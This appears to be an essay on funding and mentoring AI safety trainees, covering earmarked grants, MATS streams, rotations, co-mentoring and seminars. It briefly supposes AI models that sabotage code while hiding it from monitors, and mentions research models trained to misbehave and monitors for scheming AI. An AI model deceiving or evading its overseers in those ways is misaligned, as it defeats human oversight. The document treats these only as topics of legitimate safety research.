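Only the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship is both tied to one agenda and designed for people starting a research career, and it is by far the smallest. The larger grants can reach newcomers indirectly, for example when a professor who wins one hires a student. But the student then joins a project that someone else has defined, much as a MATS trainee does.

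Kidd has tried to fill part of the gap as a grantmaker. On Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers distribute donors' money, he asked for proposals to fund PhDs in AI safety, particularly exploratory research connecting theory with experiments. He also wanted a service to help prospective students choose a supervisor and topic. Such a service would reach students before they joined any research agenda, which none of the grants in the table does.

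### What it takes to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move established scientists to a topic that a funder has chosen. Myers studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that reserved money for particular topics. He measured how similar scientists' earlier research was to each call, looked at who applied, and estimated how much more money it would take to attract people whose work was less similar. Even a small change of direction was expensive. However, the targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers found that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

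The expense may arise partly because changing direction makes research less successful. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. The further they had moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. The pattern also appeared when the pandemic drew scientists from other fields into COVID-19 research, so struggling researchers looking for something new are not the only explanation.

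The United States has earmarked money for Alzheimer's research on a far larger scale. Annual NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose about fivefold between 2015 and 2021, to more than $3 billion. The NIH also offered supplements to scientists whose existing grants were not about Alzheimer's, so that they could add an Alzheimer's question to their work. This makes it easier to bring people in, because a laboratory studying how blood vessels age could start looking at dementia without abandoning its methods. But a laboratory can take a supplement and go back to its old subject a year later, so we can't tell from the growth in spending how many scientists changed fields. To find out, one would have to compare the later publications of scientists who got supplements with those of similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

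Trainees should be easier to redirect than the scientists Myers studied. Most have no laboratory to re-equip and few publications to build on. In summer 2023, 37% of MATS trainees had no degree beyond a bachelor's, and only 23% had a PhD or were working toward one. Some will accept a stream that ranks low among their preferences. If an earmark creates an extra place in a selective program, someone will probably take it without extra pay.

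Keeping trainees in neglected areas may be harder than attracting them. A tenured professor who tries a neglected topic still has a job if it goes badly, while a trainee has to convince an employer or funder within months. Researchers also advance partly by being cited, and *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) cites earlier findings that this can crowd people into established fields. Reserved money can replace the salary a trainee gives up by choosing a small agenda, but it cannot supply colleagues to read and cite the work.

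AI tools may further draw researchers toward established fields. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes how James Evans and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers and found that the tools favored established fields over new ideas. Scientists who used them also published over three times as many papers and advanced faster in their careers. A trainee in an area where the tools work less well could therefore fall behind her peers even with equally good funding.

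### Do applicants just relabel their work?

Applicants have an obvious reason to describe their existing work in the funder's terms, and it can be hard to tell whether they have. For example, one of UK AISI's 60 grants will fund Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a method for training AI models that Silverstein had developed with G. Bruno De Luca. According to AISI, they will study whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance, which would interest almost anyone who trains models. They will also examine whether the method's predictability can be used to steer training away from misaligned results, an alignment question they might not have asked without the grant. If only the first part succeeds, the fund will mostly have paid for research on optimization.

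Another grant went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT. They will apply the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, which, unlike people, can be designed to forget. The fund was meant to attract people like them, who bring established tools to a new question. If a funder rejected every proposal that built on an applicant's earlier work, every applicant would have to face the full pivot penalty.

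The important question is what the applicant would have done without the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation comes close to asking this, since it judges proposals partly on how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. It also draws a sharp boundary by generally excluding work on aligning one AI system with one person, even though that technically involves two agents. AISI's central questions were how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things and how to design systems that do not attempt them, and much safety research could qualify under either.

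As another safeguard, AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor from its staff, who spent several weeks helping to improve the proposal. A good sponsor can turn a loosely relevant project into one that answers an alignment question, but this help can also teach applicants to make an unchanged project sound more relevant. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the final proposals, so they at least could not vote on projects they had helped to shape.

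In a training program, the mentor may be the one who relabels work to fit the funding. A stream can qualify for agent foundations money because of its description, while its trainees spend the summer running ordinary evaluations. Checking the finished projects would expose this, but if payment depended on them, a trainee who tried agent foundations and concluded that it's a dead end could have to choose between saying so and keeping her stipend. She shouldn't have to, because she has learned what the program was supposed to help her learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation lets fellows depart from their original proposals, but they can renew only if they stay within cooperative AI. That rule is better suited to building up one area than to helping newcomers compare several.

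### Can money produce mentors?

MATS's long search for governance mentors suggests that money cannot always buy supervision. If an agenda has four experienced researchers, all busy, paying for ten trainees will not help much. It may even make things worse, because the program might assign the trainees to someone who can't supervise them well.

Over a longer period, though, a funder can enlarge the pool of potential mentors. AISI's grants did this by bringing established academics into alignment. These academics already know how to supervise students, and their grants can pay for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers to work on the projects. Many of them lack experience with alignment, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers them an expert from the institute's alignment team to discuss ideas with. A student in one of these groups could in effect have two mentors, one for the methods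 and one for the problem.

UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months and would not pay for a full four-year PhD. It also wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing an agreement, although applicants could plan extra time for recruitment. On this schedule, a professor is likely to choose a student already in the department. That student may meet alignment research for the first time, which is valuable, but someone trying to enter the field from outside has less of a chance.

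Grantmakers can also look for mentors instead of waiting for proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes recruiting founders as part of the job. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, targets important problems that nobody has taken on. A new organization can eventually supervise its own trainees, but in its first year it may draw experienced researchers away from mentoring, because they are the people most able to found it.

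Reserving money for trainee places works best when an area has capable mentors with spare time. If it has none, funders have to support researchers first and should not expect many more trainees in the next round. Funders cannot tell these two situations apart by counting trainees alone.

### Who decides what is neglected?

An agenda may have few researchers because nobody has noticed its promise, or because many people have considered and rejected it. A funder cannot tell which by counting researchers. UK AISI set out to support underrated areas, but acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate. It explained that some areas had more detail because it and its collaborators had worked on them, and that readers should not take this as a ranking. Whether an area seems neglected also depends on where one looks. Debate may have been neglected in university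 economics departments, but its broader area, oversight and control, was already the largest track at MATS.

Experts also disagree about which areas have had too little support. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Dan Braun argued that jobs and funding favored unambitious research, and praised people who had taken risks on ambitious directions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control group Redwood Research, replied that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's mathematical work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have done something else. If he is right, earmarking money for interpretability ten years ago, when it was neglected, would have been a mistake, but it would have looked successful because it would have attracted many researchers, trained many newcomers and produced plenty of papers.

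Shlegeris, one of MATS's advisors, is also one of the experts UK AISI said would guide the fund's research focus. Both organizations consulted other people too, but there are few people to consult. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that perhaps 30 to 60 people made AI safety grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the same experts advise the funders and the training programs, an agenda they consider hopeless can lose both its research grants and its trainees. Adding a funder that consults the same experts doesn't help much.

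The best reply to this objection is that no single funder has to be right. The Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation have such different lists that they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Members of AISI's coalition could also score applications by their own criteria, which gave an unusual proposal more than one chance. This was the point of Kidd's remark about diversification. Funders who disagree are useful to a program even if several are wrong, as long as none of them can decide most of the mentor list.

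Better counts would prevent some errors. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams listed by four training programs, including MATS, and labeled each with its research themes. A funder could use a map like this to check whether an area is missing from all the programs or only from the one it knows best. Deciding whether the area deserves more people would still take judgment.

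### When the money stops

When AISI announced its 60 awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Someone who spent the spring developing a proposal would have had to look elsewhere for funding. The 60 projects still had their grants, but a student hired for a one-year project could no longer plan on a second round to continue it.

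Several funders could also run short at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety money depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how badly a collapse in the value of AI companies would hurt the field. Beyond the money expected from those companies' employees, he suspected that some of the main donors also had much of their wealth tied to AI. A program whose five funders all depend on the same share prices is less secure than it looks, even if they disagree about research.

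If a program has to cut places, small agendas would probably lose theirs first, because the program will want to keep the mentors whom most of its advisors rate highly. A funder can protect its trainees by committing money for longer, but it can then support fewer of them. The money that would put ten trainees through a three-month program would, at the same monthly cost, support only two through the program and a year-long extension. Ten places would do more to broaden that summer's cohort, but the two longer places may be better if the funder wants people still working on the agenda the following year.

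## More than one mentor: pooled streams, co-mentors and rotations

A trainee who spends the whole summer with one mentor may get to know only one research agenda, even if the program has money and mentors for every agenda. Giving each trainee more than one mentor could introduce them to more agendas without adding places to the program.

Suppose one mentor works on interpretability, another on AI control and a third on debate. They could form a pooled stream, in which they choose trainees together and decide later who works with whom. Each trainee would hear about all three agendas at the start but end up working on one. Two of the mentors could also co-mentor a single project, with both advising its trainee throughout. Or a trainee could do rotations, working for each mentor for a couple of weeks before committing to one. Only rotations guarantee that she does some research on all three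 agendas, but they take the most time.

### The pitch week

In summer 2026, MATS had a pooled stream called the "megastream". Applicants applied once to be considered for every mentor in the pool, though they could name mentors they particularly wanted to work with. A trainee who arrived in June had a place in the stream but no project yet.

Mentorship started with a pitch session that Anthropic ran. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations described projects they wanted to supervise, and trainees could pitch ideas of their own. Trainees then had about a week to try projects and look for early signs that they would fail. They submitted their preferences, and the stream assigned projects from week 2.

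Whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor, made the main decisions at its milestones and was the first person the team went to for advice. Other supervisors could join as co-mentors. They came to meetings as needed, and some were as involved as the primary mentor. Project teams met their mentors weekly, and some teams also held short daily meetings without them.

In most streams, applicants pick mentors from written descriptions and perhaps an interview, months before the program begins. In the pooled stream, trainees chose mentors after hearing the pitches and doing a little of the work. By then a trainee might have learned that a dataset is unusable, or that a mentor takes three days to answer a message.

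In a week, though, a trainee who tries two projects has only two and a half working days for each, and one who tries four has little more than a day. That may be enough for a small experiment on an existing model, but it is hardly enough to learn why someone in AI control might doubt that interpretability will be ready in time, or to judge whether they are right.

The trial's purpose also limits what a trainee learns from it. She looks for early signs of failure to judge whether a project can produce results by the end of August, but two days of coding won't show her whether the agenda behind it would make AI safer. An ambitious project may look bad in this kind of test only because nobody knows yet how to do it.

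Anthropic uses a similar system in its fellowship, which lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentors. The projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, so although fellows have many to choose from, all of them reflect one organization's view of which problems matter.

### One pool, one kind of research

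The summer pool covered AI control, scalable oversight, model internals, model welfare, security and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Several of these are separate agendas, so a trainee could split the week between a control project and an interpretability project and gain some experience of both.

All of them involve experiments on language models, however. Such short trials are possible largely because the code for running a model in a control experiment is also useful for an interpretability one. Work that doesn't use this shared code is harder to sample. In the agent foundations stream, Abram Demski expected to need until about week 2 just to settle on a topic with his trainees, so someone who tried his agenda for two days would probably only have time to read.

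A trainee in the pool will therefore hear mentors disagree about which experiments to run. She is less likely to meet anyone who thinks experiments on current models are the wrong place to start, although whether to start there is one of the field's deeper disagreements.

For the autumn round, MATS listed an "Anthropic Stream" with the same topics, a pitch session and a week of trials. Its description did not mention pitches from other organizations. OpenAI had its own pool, and MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* listed 18 tentative mentors for it. Twelve named alignment training methods as an interest, nine named control and monitoring, five named interpretability, and only one named theoretical alignment.

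Most trainees in the OpenAI stream could expect to work closely with one or two of the 18 mentors, on something that fit the mentors' ongoing research. According to the stream's description, it also mattered more for applicants to have a concrete overlap with one or two mentors' interests than to have broad interest. This is reasonable advice for anyone who wants a productive ten weeks, but it favors applicants who already know what they want to work on, and they benefit least from a pool of mentors.

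If each company keeps a separate pool, trainees will hear from fewer organizations before they choose. They may have as many topics to choose from, but colleagues at one company often use the same models and tools and have debated one another for years. A control researcher from Redwood might tell a trainee something about an Anthropic project that nobody at Anthropic would think of.

### Two mentors on one project

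Co-mentoring takes almost no time away from a trainee's project, because she can start it on the first day. Its benefit depends on the second mentor. MATS expected a typical trainee at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. That comes to three weeks out of twelve, far more than a pitch session provides, but all of it goes to the center's own research program. In one autumn stream on getting AI systems to reason well about hard conceptual questions, two mentors offered to supervise trainees jointly, with one or the other more involved depending on the project. They also shared an agenda, so the second mentor would mainly be useful when the first was traveling or stuck.

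Co-mentors from different agendas would make a trainee compare those agendas when choosing what to work on. Suppose her project is about catching a model that sabotages the code it writes. A control researcher might want to know how often a monitor misses sabotage when the model is trying to hide it. An interpretability researcher might ask whether the plan can be detected in the model's internal activity before it acts. If the trainee has time for only one of these experiments, she has to decide which would be more informative and defend her choice to the mentor who would have chosen the other.

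The mentors could also push the project in conflicting directions. MATS's pooled stream avoids this and keeps the project moving by giving the primary mentor the main say at milestones. But if the co-mentor is overruled every time, the trainee works on only one agenda and hears objections to it each week, though that may still be worth an hour a week.

Some evidence on joint supervision comes from universities. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied 95,502 scientists, mainly in mathematics, physics and chemistry, who finished their PhDs after 1945 and before 2000. They measured success by how many PhD students each scientist later supervised. Each additional supervisor was associated with about 28% lower odds of never supervising anyone, and with about 29% more students among those in a position to supervise. The researchers acknowledged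 that good students may attract more supervisors, but thought the resulting bias was small because they had controlled for how many students the supervisors had trained.

They then looked at the 9,296 scientists with exactly two supervisors and measured how far apart those supervisors were in the academic family tree, which links supervisors to their students. The scale ran from 0, when one supervisor had trained the other, to 1, when they had no known academic ancestor in common. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with the scientist later having about 7% more students, but also with about 14% higher odds of having none. Wuestman and colleagues describe distant supervisors as a "high-risk, high-gain" choice.

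Neither effect is large, and the academic family tree is a crude guide to what people work on. Two mathematicians who had the same supervisor in 1970 could be in unrelated fields by 1990. Still, the risk seems more relevant than the gain in a twelve-week program. A trainee who discovers in week 5 that her mentors want incompatible things has to present in week 12, whereas a doctoral student would have years to resolve the conflict.

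### When the first match is wrong

Switching mentors is the traditional remedy. MATS reported in 2023 that some trainees had done this. They seem to have been leaving a line of research as well as a mentor, and other mentors evidently had room for them.

But switching is a slow way to explore, because a trainee first has to work on one agenda long enough to lose interest in it. In 2023, MATS wanted research plans one month into the in-person phase, so anyone who switched after that had already written a plan for the project they were abandoning. Switching is also awkward, because the mentor a trainee leaves could have endorsed them for the extension. In a rotation, everyone changes mentors, so nobody has to explain why they are leaving.

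In summer 2026, 37% of those who accepted offers from MATS got their first-choice stream and 61% got one of their top three, according to *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis from May 2026. Another 17% joined a stream that was not on their list of choices, often because they had not submitted a list. Excluding this group, the shares rise to 44% for first choices and 73% for the top three.

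The matching worked fairly well by the applicants' own preferences. We can tell much less about agendas, since an applicant's third choice could be a third interpretability stream or a different agenda. The analysis also counts streams rather than projects, so someone who got her first choice by joining the megastream could still have missed her favorite project in week 2.

More importantly, applicants ranked the streams before working with any of these mentors. A trainee's first choice can be a mistake, and without experience of the alternatives she may never find out. She may also do well in a stream she ranked sixth. Getting more people into their first-choice streams would not help in either case.

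Mentors also choose with limited information. According to *MATS fellow selection*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their trainees in three earlier rounds. A trial period would let mentors see people work before taking them on, which is probably the best argument for it to put to mentors who don't care about breadth.

### What happens in laboratory rotations

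No alignment program appears to have published an account of running true rotations. MATS's pitch week is the closest equivalent. Most knowledge about rotations comes from American doctoral programs in biology and related fields, where they are routine.

The pharmacology program described in Georgetown University's *Research Rotations* is typical. Students are admitted to the program rather than to a particular laboratory. They rotate full time in their first summer and part time during the following autumn and spring before choosing a thesis advisor. The rotations are meant to help them find a good match, learn new methods and see a range of approaches to science, and students are not expected to complete a project.

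From 1998, a training program of the US National Science Foundation helped to spread rotations by requiring the science students it supported to be in doctoral programs that offered them. The aim was to broaden students' education without making it shallower. The program supported more than 4,000 doctoral students in science and engineering in its first decade. A funder of alignment training could similarly pay for the usual places, whatever the agenda, but only in programs that let trainees try several mentors.

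For *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations*, Maher, Wofford and colleagues (2019) interviewed 42 students at nine well-funded American universities about their rotations. They held 83 interviews, first in the students' first year and again after their second. Every program required at least two rotations and most required three, each lasting seven to ten weeks.

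Some students changed their scientific interests considerably after a single rotation. One had always said she would never do a certain type of science, but she tried it and joined that laboratory. A program that wants trainees to consider more than one agenda would hope for such changes. Maher and colleagues did not report how often they happened, and had no comparison group of students who never rotated, some of whom presumably change their minds too. Firmer evidence that a brief encounter can matter comes from undergraduates. In *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr found that near-random assignment to write a first-year paper in economics made students 2.7 percentage points more likely to major in it.

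Other students used their rotations to avoid surprises. One picked a laboratory because its research was much like his undergraduate work, and called it a "comfort pick". Another described classmates who found the laboratory they wanted and then stopped caring about their next rotation. If alignment trainees could choose freely, some would no doubt rotate through three interpretability mentors. A program could require one rotation in a different track, but a few trainees would just wait for it to end.

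Students can also rotate in a laboratory that has no permanent place for them, which had happened to at least one student at each of the nine universities. One of them learned this within two weeks and was not allowed to switch. An alignment program could avoid most of this by having mentors say beforehand how many trainees they can keep, which they already tell MATS.

MATS does better than these universities in one respect, because its pitch sessions give everyone at least some of the same information. Students at only two of the nine universities described sessions where heads of laboratories talked to newcomers about their work. Elsewhere students relied heavily on gossip, including horror stories about particular supervisors. Pitch sessions presumably don't include such warnings.

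### Do students choose the science or the supervisor?

*Finding a Fit* (2020), by the same research group, examined how these 42 students chose a laboratory after rotating. Mentoring style mattered to 88% of them and their relationship with the supervisor to 83%. About three quarters considered the research project, and 67% considered the other people in the laboratory. Nobody chose on the basis of the project and the colleagues alone. Thirteen students explained how they had weighed these factors, and four of them put people ahead of research.

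People may weigh a laboratory's working practices even before a rotation starts. Wofford and Blaney, in *(Re)shaping the socialization of scientific labs*, interviewed 54 women doing doctorates in science and engineering and found that they chose rotation laboratories partly on social cues about these practices.

This is reasonable, since a doctoral student will spend about five years with the person she picks. But it complicates using rotations to broaden agendas. If a trainee tries agent foundations and AI control and stays with control because that mentor explains things better, she has probably made a good decision, but she hasn't learned much about whether agent foundations is worth pursuing. One mentor who explains badly does less harm to an agenda with ten mentors than to an agenda with only one in the program, where every trainee who rotates through will leave with the same poor impression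 of it.

Rotations didn't always produce a lasting match either. Five of the 42 students left the first laboratory they joined, three because the supervisor could not pay for them and two because the fit was poor. One of those two said his supervisor stopped trying to be nice once there were no more rotating students to recruit. Three others had expected a closely involved supervisor and got a distant one. If students can misjudge supervisors this way after seven to ten weeks, more of them will after two weeks.

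Trials aren't necessarily quicker in computational work, even though nobody has to wait for cells to grow. According to *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award*, a profile of the computational biologist James Zou, anyone who wants to do a PhD in his group first works with him on a small project for two to three months. That is about as long as a whole round of MATS.

### Learning from mentors who differ

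A trainee could also have several mentors over a career. In science, many people finish a PhD with one mentor and then do a postdoc with another. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers who had done both, mostly in neuroscience and other life sciences.

Liénard and colleagues measured how similar people's research was from the words in their abstracts, leaving out papers that mentor and trainee wrote together. They counted a trainee as having continued in academia if he or she later trained at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, which about 60% never did. Those who continued tended to have had mentors whose work was less similar to each other's, while their own work was closer to that of both mentors. Liénard and colleagues concluded that trainees do better when they combine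 the ideas of mentors with different expertise.

The evidence is stronger for the first half of this than for the second. In a statistical model that considered the factors together, trainees with dissimilar mentors still had better odds of continuing, as did those who were close to their postdoctoral mentor. Closeness to the PhD mentor predicted too little to be included in the final model. The number of people the mentors had trained also predicted continuing better than how different the mentors were.

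Someone able to master two fields might have done well with any pair of mentors, and a study of past careers can't rule this out. The study measured whether people stayed in academia, which doesn't tell us whether they chose different topics. For alignment training, it supports one long mentorship after another rather than a rotation, because these researchers spent years with each mentor, long enough to publish in both areas. The closest equivalent would be a trainee who completes a full program in interpretability and then takes a job in AI control.

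The two large studies of mentors seem to disagree. Liénard and colleagues found that people with dissimilar mentors were more likely to go on to train others, whereas Wuestman and colleagues found that people with distant supervisors were slightly more likely never to do so. The studies may disagree because they measured difference in different ways. Even in Liénard and colleagues' study, distance in the academic family tree did not help predict careers, while similarity of abstracts did. Timing may also explain the disagreement. A researcher who has one mentor after the other can absorb the first approach before meeting the second, but a student with two supervisors has to satisfy both at once. If timing is the reason, rotations would be better than co-mentors, provided they were long enough for a trainee to absorb each mentor's approach.

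### Six weeks out of twelve

The next MATS round will last twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. Three two-week rotations would take six of them.

| Before committing to a mentor | Weeks used | Left in a 12-week round | Left in a 10-week round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch session and trials | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Two two-week rotations | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Three two-week rotations | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The real loss is somewhat smaller. A trainee who returns to one of her three mentors can pick up what she started there, so she gets eight weeks on that project in a twelve-week round instead of six. Trainees with a single mentor don't get a full twelve weeks of research either, because most of them spend part of the early weeks settling the project's scope with their mentor, according to *Applying to MATS*. If that takes two weeks, they get ten weeks of research, compared with roughly six to eight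 for a trainee who rotates.

Biology students spend a much smaller part of their training on rotations. Three rotations of seven to ten weeks take 21 to 30 weeks, or 8% to 12% of a five-year PhD. The same share of a twelve-week program would be about one to one and a half weeks, roughly the length of the pitch week. MATS's pooled stream therefore spends about the same share of its time on exploring as a biology PhD does. But participants can't do much in that time, because learning an agenda's methods takes about as long in a short program as in a long one.

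The schedule adds to the problem, because after three rotations trainees would be choosing a mentor just as their midpoint research plan was due. Reviewers would then judge their extension applications partly on a project that had barely begun.

The pressure to publish is another obstacle to rotations. Projects in MATS's pooled stream usually lead to a paper with the trainee as first or joint first author, often with funding to finish it after the program. More than 65% of fellows in Anthropic's program have published work from it. A trainee who rotated would compete for the same jobs as people who had spent eleven weeks on one project. She might think the field would be better off if everyone rotated and still sensibly refuse to do it herself. Georgetown's students can leave their rotation projects unfinished because they have years left to finish something else.

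Some mentors would object for another reason. One mentor in the autumn round, whose stream built monitors to catch AI systems that scheme, advised trainees to spend all their working time on the project because he thought they would learn the most that way. He may well be right about research skills. A trainee who takes one study from a vague question to a defensible result learns things she wouldn't learn from starting three promising ones, including how it feels when the main result disappears in week 9. The advice is less convincing for choosing an agenda, because a trainee who spends all her time on one project has no time to compare it with others.

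### The cost to mentors

Three rotations triple the number of introductions mentors have to give, but they don't increase the number of weekly meetings, because each trainee still has one mentor at a time. Suppose a mentor needs five hours to introduce a newcomer to the problem, the code and the earlier work. In a round like summer 2026, with 120 trainees and 100 mentors, introductions would normally take 600 hours, or six per mentor. With three rotations they would take 1,800 hours, or 18 per mentor, and the average mentor would introduce 3.6 trainees but continue working with only 1.2 of them.

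Giving every trainee a co-mentor would take about as much mentor time as rotations. If the co-mentor attends a one-hour meeting each week for twelve weeks, that adds 1,440 hours across the program, compared with 1,200 for rotations. The five hours are a guess, so these totals are rough, but they suggest that neither arrangement clearly takes less mentor time. The difference is large for trainees, because co-mentoring lets them keep their full twelve weeks.

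Rotations are a gamble, especially for small agendas. A mentor in agent foundations might spend half a working week introducing four people to the subject and lose all of them to AI control. But the mentor might also keep someone who would never have applied to the stream, and one more trainee would make a noticeable difference to an agenda with only five. A larger agenda such as interpretability could lose several people without much changing.

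### Shorter trials and longer programs

The easiest change would be to keep the pitch week and ask every trainee to spend two days of it on an agenda they had not planned to work on. This would take no extra time, and a program could assign those agendas at random to test whether the two days made any difference. The pool would first have to include mentors who work in other ways, such as theorists, and they would need to prepare something a newcomer can do in two days, perhaps a short proof with a known gap.

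Two two-week rotations would be a compromise. They would leave eight weeks after the trainee chooses a project. If she returns to one she started in a rotation, she would spend ten weeks on it in total. She could compare only two agendas, but most trainees now try only one, and two weeks is enough to get an experiment running and see it go wrong.

Full rotations make more sense when people stay longer. Six weeks of rotations would take up about 16% of the total time for a trainee who continues for another six months, and about 9% for one who continues for a year. That is close to the share in a biology PhD. According to MATS, roughly 80% of those who applied for the extension in recent rounds got it, but trainees can't count on it in week 1, and one who has spent half the program rotating has less work to show when she applies.

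MATS could avoid this by offering some trainees the longer period from the start, but it would have to commit the money before seeing any of their research. It could also let trainees apply for the extension with a short report on each rotation instead of a research plan, but mentors would then have to endorse people they had supervised for only two weeks.

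## Seminars, discussion groups and shared housing across streams

Rotations take weeks away from a trainee's research, while seminars, discussion groups and shared housing take less time. The trainee keeps one mentor and one project, and meets people from other agendas in the evenings or for an hour or two during the week. MATS reported in 2023 that trainees generally shared an office with their own stream, but that staff tried to mix streams when assigning housing and discussion groups. An interpretability trainee could therefore live with someone who worked on agent foundations. MATS also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another about alignment.

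All this supported the advice to "download but don't defer" to a mentor's models. Not deferring is easier for a trainee who knows someone who rejects the mentor's model and can explain why. Mixed housing also comes closer to addressing Adam Shimi's complaint than arguing with a mentor does, because a housemate from another stream hasn't learned to describe the problem in the mentor's terms. But the housemate is also a newcomer, and a trainee who hears about agent foundations only from someone who started it in June may reject a version that no experienced researcher would defend.

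In winter 2023-24, most MATS trainees lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley with six detached buildings. One mentor found it good for informal interactions but "not great for work". Rocket and colleagues report that by the end of the program, the median trainee knew five more people they could ask for professional advice and five more potential collaborators. Remote trainees reported smaller increases, though only five of the 63 were remote throughout. These counts include people from a trainee's own stream and people outside MATS, so they can't show how many of the new contacts worked on a different agenda.

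Shared housing can only mix trainees who are in the same city. For autumn 2026, MATS offered offices in Berkeley or London, depending on the mentor's preference. A mentor's choice of city therefore limits which other trainees theirs can live with. If most theory mentors chose one city and most governance mentors the other, their trainees would rarely meet, however staff assigned the rooms.

### What should the seminars teach?

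In spring 2023, an open letter urged MATS to teach trainees more from other disciplines, especially the philosophy of science. Its author had looked through the previous round's seminars and found little on how to do research well, apart from a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing. University students learn research methods from their advisors over several years, but MATS trainees have only a few months, and some mentors are better at teaching these methods than others. The author therefore wanted the program to teach research methods directly, and proposed extra seminar hours on scientific method, research strategy and ethics. In the discussion that followed, the author also suggested inviting the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark.

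MATS replied that it had already run workshops on research strategy and was planning others on originality. It based its curriculum on a "T-model" of research, which combines breadth (reviewing literature, collecting tools from different fields, noticing gaps), depth in one project, and epistemology (here including identifying threat models and breaking a problem into parts). MATS was open to a single seminar on ethics but did not want to make the subject a regular part of the curriculum, because it thought most trainees would gain more from reading related to their projects. The organizer who replied was intrigued by the idea of inviting Metzinger or Clark, but worried that such talks might encourage trainees to imagine advanced AI as humanlike.

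In the same discussion, the letter's author suggested that five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, would be enough for the field, and that researchers should mostly develop and combine existing approaches rather than add more. Seminars on scientific method could still help with the problem Shimi described. A trainee who has studied why promising research programs failed in other sciences can ask whether her mentor's program has the same weakness, even if she has never tried an alternative.

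MATS held 23 seminars in summer 2023 and concluded that this was too many, because the added breadth did not justify the low attendance. Trainees rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones on a ten-point scale, although this may partly reflect which researchers lived nearby. They also rated talks by fellow trainees well, even compared with those by experienced researchers.

### Twelve seminars and a rating of 6.8

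MATS cut the number of guest seminars to 12 in winter 2023-24. Buck Shlegeris gave two. The other speakers included Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate computing power. Mentors from that round gave four of the 12 seminars, so trainees in other streams had a chance to question them. Trainees invited at least three more guests themselves.

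The average rating was 6.8 out of 10, where 1 meant that the seminar was not worth attending and 10 meant that it had significantly updated the trainee's research interests or priorities. The average doesn't show how often seminars changed trainees' minds or came close to doing so, because very different sets of ratings could produce it. If every rating was a 6, 7 or 8, nobody reported a significant update. But a fifth of the ratings could have been 10s if the rest were 6s, and as many as 64% could have been 10s if the rest were 1s.

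Even if we knew the number of 10s, we could not work out how many people changed direction. Trainees rated each seminar separately, so an enthusiastic trainee could contribute 12 ratings by going to all 12, and the ratings leave out anyone who went to none. The surveys were optional, and people who found a talk forgettable may have skipped them. A trainee could also give a 10 because a talk persuaded her to stay with her mentor's agenda. To count changes of direction, MATS would have had to ask each trainee which agenda she favored before and after the seminars.

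The seminars were more valuable than expected in 33% of ratings and less valuable in 23%. Those that were about as valuable as expected also averaged 6.8, so trainees seem to have gone mostly to talks they already thought would be fairly good. Choosing talks this way makes trainees less likely to be surprised by an unfamiliar agenda.

### Seven discussions in ten weeks

The strategy discussions were a more deliberate attempt to make trainees question their assumptions. In each of the first seven weeks of winter 2023-24, trainees joined a group for an hour or an hour and a half, unless they opted out. Former trainees and other people from the field led the groups. Each week's readings and questions covered an issue that might affect which research is worth doing, such as how hard alignment is or what governance measures would reduce risk.

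Only one of the seven topics was directly about how to prioritize AI safety research, but the others could also affect which agenda a trainee chooses. For example, a trainee who comes to believe that dangerous AI will closely resemble today's language models has more reason to run experiments on them, while one who expects a very different kind of system may find theory more attractive. These discussions can show a trainee which assumptions her mentor's agenda depends on, but they will not teach her the methods used in other agendas.

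The median trainee attended four of the seven discussions. When MATS asked about the number of discussions, 51% would have preferred fewer and another 5.7% many fewer. One trainee said that a session and its reading took about half a day, which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached. At that rate, all seven would take three and a half working days, or 7% of a ten-week program. Most trainees wanted fewer discussions even though this is far less time than two two-week rotations would take.

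The trainees' complaints point to different remedies. One trainee found the material basic for anyone who already read LessWrong, the forum where much alignment work appears, and another wanted more technical readings. Many wanted stronger facilitation. Two said some of the subjects would have come up in conversation anyway. But one trainee said the random groups introduced them to people they would not otherwise have met, including some who talked about little except AI safety.

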